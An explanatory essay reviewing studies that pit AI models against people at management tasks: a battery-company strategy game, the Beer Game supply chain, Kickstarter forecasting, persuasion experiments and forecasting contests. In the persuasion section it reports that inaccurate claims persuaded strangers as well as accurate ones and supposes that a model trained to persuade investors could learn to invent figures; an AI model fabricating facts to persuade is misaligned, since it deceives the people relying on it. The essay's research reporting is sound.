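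The experiment described in heise online's *AI as boss* is poor evidence of a weakness peculiar to AI. The managers made the same mistake as GPT-4o, chasing short-term growth, and the board dismissed them sooner than the students. The researchers compared the model with only the two best students and the two best managers, so it was outscoring some of the strongest players. The usual summary, that AI manages well but can't handle surprises, omits both details. The experiment also tested only one model, now more than two years old, in a game designed by Mudassir's own company.

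*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 models on a game that business schools use for teaching. The player runs a battery maker for eight years and divides a small research budget between an established battery, which brings in about 80% of revenue at first, and a new technology that takes years of spending to pay off. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the established battery. The best players usually keep that battery profitable while investing early, but modestly, in the new technology.

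Advice on winning this game is public, so Allen and McDonald changed all the names in the game. When they asked six models how to win the original version, four gave answers that matched the teaching materials, but none could give useful advice about the renamed version. The models were therefore probably not recalling a solution, although they could still use general ideas about new technology from management books.

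The researchers used the first attempts of 249 MBA students for comparison. Each student spent an hour or two on the game, with no grade at stake. Their course gave them one advantage by covering how new technologies displace old ones.

Several models from around early 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, beat the students' average. Later, generally stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell below it because they neglected the new battery, though they made good profits from the old one. GPT-5, for example, paused all research on the new battery because of the long wait for results. Up to early 2025, models that did better on a test of graduate-level science also ran the company better, but among the later models this relationship reversed.

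The scoring explains some of this. Allen and McDonald averaged three results: total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology. They first put each result on a scale from 0 to 1:

scaled result = (result − worst result) ÷ (best result − worst result)

A hypothetical company that scored 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.1 for the new technology would average 0.43, while one that scored 0.6 on all three would average 0.6. The instructions did not say which result mattered most, so concentrating on profit was defensible, but it lost a model points. When the researchers told the later models to focus on the new technology, the models improved only slightly and the virtual board tended to dismiss them earlier, so their choice of goal was not the whole problem. The newest models may be more patient, since Claude Fable 5 accepted early losses in its best run of CEO-Bench.

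### Ordering stock

The Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, tests a smaller part of management. Four players run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, each supplying the one before it. Every week they decide only how much beer to order. They can't talk to one another, only the shop sees what customers buy, and deliveries take about two weeks. A player who runs short often forgets the beer already on its way and orders too much, and the error grows as it passes up the chain.

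In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put AI agents in all four positions and ran the game 30 times with each model. They compared the agents' costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students. Older models' costs were roughly double the students'. Costs were 33% lower than the students' with GPT-5 mini and 77% lower with Qwen-3 4B, an open model with only four billion weights. Better information and limits on spending raised the largest saving to 80%.

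Costs varied widely between runs of the same game. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in its worst run. The savings Long and colleagues report imply that the students averaged between 5,900 and 6,900, so a firm that relied on GPT-5 mini could have done much worse than with an average team of students. Qwen's worst run cost 2,847, still less than half the students' average.

Long and colleagues tried to make Qwen more reliable by sampling 10 or 100 answers for each order and taking the most common one. This made little difference, because voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes repeatedly, such as overreacting to a shortage. Reinforcement learning on simulated supply chains made the agents more reliable. Ordering stock is easy to simulate and score, so a developer can train a model to do it directly instead of relying on transfer.

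People won a much smaller contest at the same game. In Happily Labs' *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans* (2026), four AI teams spent 2.6 times as much as two human teams over 32 weeks. The agents ran on a small model that kept no memory of its strategy from week to week, and some of the people had played before. Happily sells software that tracks how information moves between people, so the result suits its business. A rule that simply passed each order up the chain cost 1,472, less than the people's 1,814 and the agents' 4,709.

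### Judging new businesses

Early studies of business plans mostly measured whether models agreed with experts, though agreement doesn't show that either was right. In one that Allen and McDonald describe, GPT-3.5's ratings of start-up strategies had a correlation of 0.52 with those of expert judges.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) instead compared predictions with what later happened. The researchers used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. All the projects had started after the models' training data ended, so no model could have read the results. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons (30 × 29), which the researchers turned into a ranking. They also recruited 346 managers online to compare projects using the same information,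 and three investors with MBAs ranked the projects under supervision.

The researchers then compared these rankings with the money each project raised. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking, and 0 would mean no relationship. People scored between 0.04 and 0.45, several models scored above 0.60, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74. Gemini put about 79% of pairs of projects in the right order, compared with about 60% for the best human forecaster and 50% for guessing.

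This is a large lead on a task where models could not look up the answers. But 30 projects are a small sample from one market, and raising money from the public is different from delivering the product or making a profit. Nobody could have known before the results came in that Gemini would be the best of the many models tested. *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026) reports that Csaszar stops short of claiming that the "chess moment" has arrived. Strategy has no world champion for a model to beat, so it is hard to know how good the best human is.

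### Persuading people

In the contests over persuasion, the people had better preparation and much stronger incentives. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which models and people tried to influence a total of 6,923 strangers. In the first three, each stranger rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model or a person for about 14 minutes without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The table shows how far each group of people shifted opinions, compared with a chat about a non-political subject, and how much further the models shifted them.

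| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary adults | £12 an hour, and £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, bonuses of about £8 a conversation, prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, similar bonuses and prizes, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
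| 43 of those debaters after coaching | As above, with about 8 more hours of preparation | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, the same prizes, a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the proposals themselves. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AIs were leading models from four companies, with no special training. They were instructed to provide a lot of information, the method that had worked best in earlier research.

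Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The models wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human speed and length, the models only tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. A model would keep this advantage when answering thousands of shareholders by e-mail, but could lose it in a board meeting where everyone has ten minutes to speak.

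Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and the strangers could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. So a model trained to persuade investors could learn to invent figures, and a human chief executive who did that might be taken to court.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, each stranger could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

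These effects faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators or salespeople might do better than the people they tested, and that the AI's lead may not hold against someone the listener already trusts. The result is therefore weaker evidence about negotiating or leading a team. A negotiator must also decide what to concede, and if she exaggerates, the supplier may remember it next year. A manager who talks an engineer into a difficult deadline needs him to stay convinced for months.

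### Forecasting events

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly gives AI systems and people the same questions about future events. In early 2025, Wilson and Bash of Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with AI systems from 34 developers, who were competing for $30,000. The professionals clearly won on the 100 questions both groups answered. A year later, Metaculus ran a similar contest with 173 AI systems, and the professionals were still narrowly ahead.

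The site also runs the Metaculus Cup, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes as a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In 2025 a system from the company Mantic came eighth out of 549 entrants, and an AI has since won a cup. The winner of any one cup is probably lucky as well as skilled, because hundreds of entrants compete on only about fifty questions. The steady narrowing of the gap between AI and people is therefore better evidence of AI's skill than the win.

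LightningRod, which develops forecasting models, reports a similar result from ForecastBench, a public ranking. The median *superforecaster*, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, still ranks first, but the lead over the top few AI systems is no longer statistically significant. One of those systems is LightningRod's own. The comparison is also inexact because the people answered a different set of questions, in 2024.

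Developers can train models directly on forecasting, which they can't do for most of an executive's work. Thousands of forecasting questions have definite answers within months, and a program can compare a stated probability with what happened. One company has trained a model on 100,000 such questions. A model that places high in these contests may therefore have practiced forecasting itself, rather than transferred skills from other tasks.

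### People working with models

Some trials compare people who use AI with people who don't, rather than comparing AI with people. Allen and McDonald summarise two such trials of GPT-4. Among 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, access to AI raised the quality of product ideas by 0.37 standard deviations. Among 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, it raised the quality of work on a range of tasks by more than 40%. But on a case that required interpreting messy information about one company, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to recommend the right course. Their write-ups still got higher marks, so a board might well have preferred the wrong advice.

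In another trial, by Otis and colleagues, AI advice helped Kenyan entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well and harmed those whose businesses were doing badly. The owners decided what to ask and which suggestions to follow, so the trial tested their judgement as well as the model's advice. It can't show how the businesses would have done if the model had run them.

People often propose that AI should advise while a person decides, which assumes that the person can tell when the model is wrong. In the Kickstarter study, no combination of human and AI judgement that Csaszar and colleagues tried did better than the best model alone, and Smelser reports that adding people's judgement made the predictions less accurate. Executives already seem to think well of AI advice. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* cites a poll of 500 chief executives in which 94% believed that AI could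 give better counsel than at least one of their directors, though one weak director would be enough for a chief executive to believe this.

### From the parts to the whole

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model at predicting which Kickstarter projects would raise the most money, but it ran the battery company worse than the average student did and neglected the company's most promising product. The tasks differ in that each Kickstarter prediction is independent of the others, while running the battery company requires paying for research for years before it shows results.

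Researchers also do not test a representative sample of the job. They choose tasks they can score, which tend to be the ones developers can train models on most easily. Counting donations is simple, but it is hard to test whether a model or a person is better at noticing that a finance director is hiding something. A model could therefore win nearly every published contest and still be worse than people at much of the remaining work.

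Even if the sample were fair, a model could beat people at most parts of a job and still do worse overall when the parts depend on one another. Suppose a decision has five parts. A human executive gets each part right 80% of the time, while a model gets four of them right 95% of the time and the fifth only 30% of the time. The model's average is slightly higher, at 82%. But if the decision succeeds only when all five parts go right, and mistakes are independent, the person succeeds about 33% of the time and the model about 24%.

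If the model did the four parts it is good at and the person did the fifth, they would succeed about 65% of the time. The Kickstarter result isn't evidence against dividing the work this way, because it came from people and models giving opinions on the same question. But someone would have to know which part the model was bad at, and the contests cover too little of the job for anyone to learn that from them.

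The contests also supply much of the information that an executive would have to find for herself. The Kickstarter judges could read about each project but not visit its founders, which probably handicapped the investors more than the models. In the Beer Game, the stronger models did better when they learned what customers were buying that week, but lost some of that benefit when they also received five weeks of history and an analysis. A chief executive has far more information than that and has to pick out the useful parts herself.

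In almost all of these contests, the researchers had also chosen the problem. The battery game came closest to leaving that choice to the player, because its instructions did not say whether to aim for profit, revenue or growth in the new technology. The later models did badly at this game. A model could forecast demand for the old battery accurately, keep the right number in stock and persuade investors to pay for a bigger factory, when the company should have been preparing to stop making that battery.
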